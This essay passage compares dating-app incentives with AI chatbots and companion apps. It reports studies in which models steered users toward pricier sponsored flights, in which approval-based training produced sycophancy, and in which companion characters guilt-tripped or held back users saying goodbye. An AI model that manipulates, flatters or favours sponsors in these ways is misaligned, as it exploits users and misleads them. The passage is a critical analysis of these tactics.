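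### AI assistants that carry advertising

A similar conflict now arises with chatbots. Google extended advertising to its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). The paper also describes an earlier test of 23 leading models. When an operator's instructions gently encouraged the models to favour a sponsor, most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

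This shows what the models would do if an operator asked, which differs from what the large companies do now. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the companies' official policies as of May 2026 and finds that they generally label advertisements clearly. In ChatGPT, advertisements may appear below the answer for some users of the free and cheaper plans. Keeping advertisements outside the answer has the same weakness as keeping revenue out of a ranking score, because a company could still test two versions of its assistant and keep the one whose users see more advertisements.

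Users have a defence here that daters lack. *Just Ask for a Table* tested short instructions that anyone can add to a question. The most effective one cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero on two OpenAI models. Someone booking a flight can also check the price on another site. Mia can't ask Tinder for a table of all the men it left out, and she can't find out who they are from another site.

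A more important difference is that success with an assistant gives the user a reason to return. Someone whose assistant books a good flight today may come back tomorrow with a tax question, whereas a dater who succeeds has little reason to return unless the relationship ends. A company that sells its assistant by subscription also has less reason to drag a task out, because it pays for the computing power each extra message uses. Advertising weakens this advantage, since a longer conversation leaves room for more advertisements.

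AI assistants resemble dating apps more closely when users can't judge the result or won't need the service again. Someone who asks for career advice may not know for years whether it was good. A person who asks for help finding a job may stop asking once they have one.

Training on user approval creates a similar gap. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers, and people often judge an answer before they know whether it was right. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites research that links such training to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Approval is a proxy for help, much as a like is a proxy for a relationship. This problem could arise even if a developer earned nothing from its users, so it is closer to the third view of dating apps, which blames measurement, than to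 the first, which blames profit.

### Companion apps that discourage people from leaving

Companion apps offer conversations with an AI character that acts as a friend or romantic partner. Most earn money from subscriptions, extra features or advertising, so they gain when people stay. De Freitas and colleagues tested how six of them respond when a user says goodbye. They ran 200 brief chats with each app, using a language model as the user, and had it end each chat by saying it was leaving.

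| App | Replies to a goodbye that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, others hinted at something the user would miss, and a few described physically holding the user back. Flourish, which promotes wellbeing and sold no premium features at the time, did none of this.

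The contrast fits the view that business models shape behaviour, but one app is weak evidence, and the other five don't follow a simple pattern. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, yet two of them had the highest rates of the five and the third had the lowest. The study also can't show why the characters replied this way. A company may have trained them to keep people talking, or they may have learned to reply like this from romantic fiction.

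The effect on users is clearer. In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After a neutral reply, they stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When the companion instead said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the user had repeated that they wanted to leave.

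An algorithm that maximized time on the app would therefore learn to use these tactics, and a short test would show them working. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app and criticize it to others. As with clickbait on Facebook, tactics that look profitable at first may hurt the company in the long run.

In a companion app, unlike a dating app, the conversation is the product. Someone who wants company this evening gets it by staying on the app, and may want the same tomorrow. But someone who wants to become less lonely may succeed by making friends and using the app less. The company can't use messages per day to tell these users apart, so it would have to ask them what they want, just as a dating company would.

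### Is it paternalistic to rank by stated goals?

Mia said she wanted a long-term partner, but she spends every evening looking at men who say they don't want one. If the app stops showing her these men, it overrides what she chooses in favour of what she once said. She may have changed her mind, or given the respectable answer when she joined. People often ignore their stated criteria when they meet someone. A company that claims to know what its users really want can also use that claim to justify almost anything. The experiment by Stray and colleagues gives this objection some support. Researchers chose goals they thought were good for society, and users reported slightly worse experiences.

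One reply is that the company can't avoid choosing for the user, because it has to put somebody at the top of her list. Ranking by clicks assumes that her clicks show what she wants. Kleinberg and colleagues use a two-selves model to explain why that assumption can fail.

Users' choices also depend on how the company presents the options. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on. Someone who treated these choices as revealed preferences would conclude from the first default that almost nobody wanted to hide likes, and from the second that about a third of users did.

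This reply works only if the user chooses the goal. The app should ask Mia what she wants, rank accordingly and let her change her answer at any time, rather than decide for her that she ought to settle down. It can still show her the other men further down the list. It shouldn't rely on her to find the setting, because on most platforms only a few percent of people use such controls. If her behaviour contradicts her answer for several weeks, the app can ask her again, which respects her more than guessing from either the answer or the behaviour.
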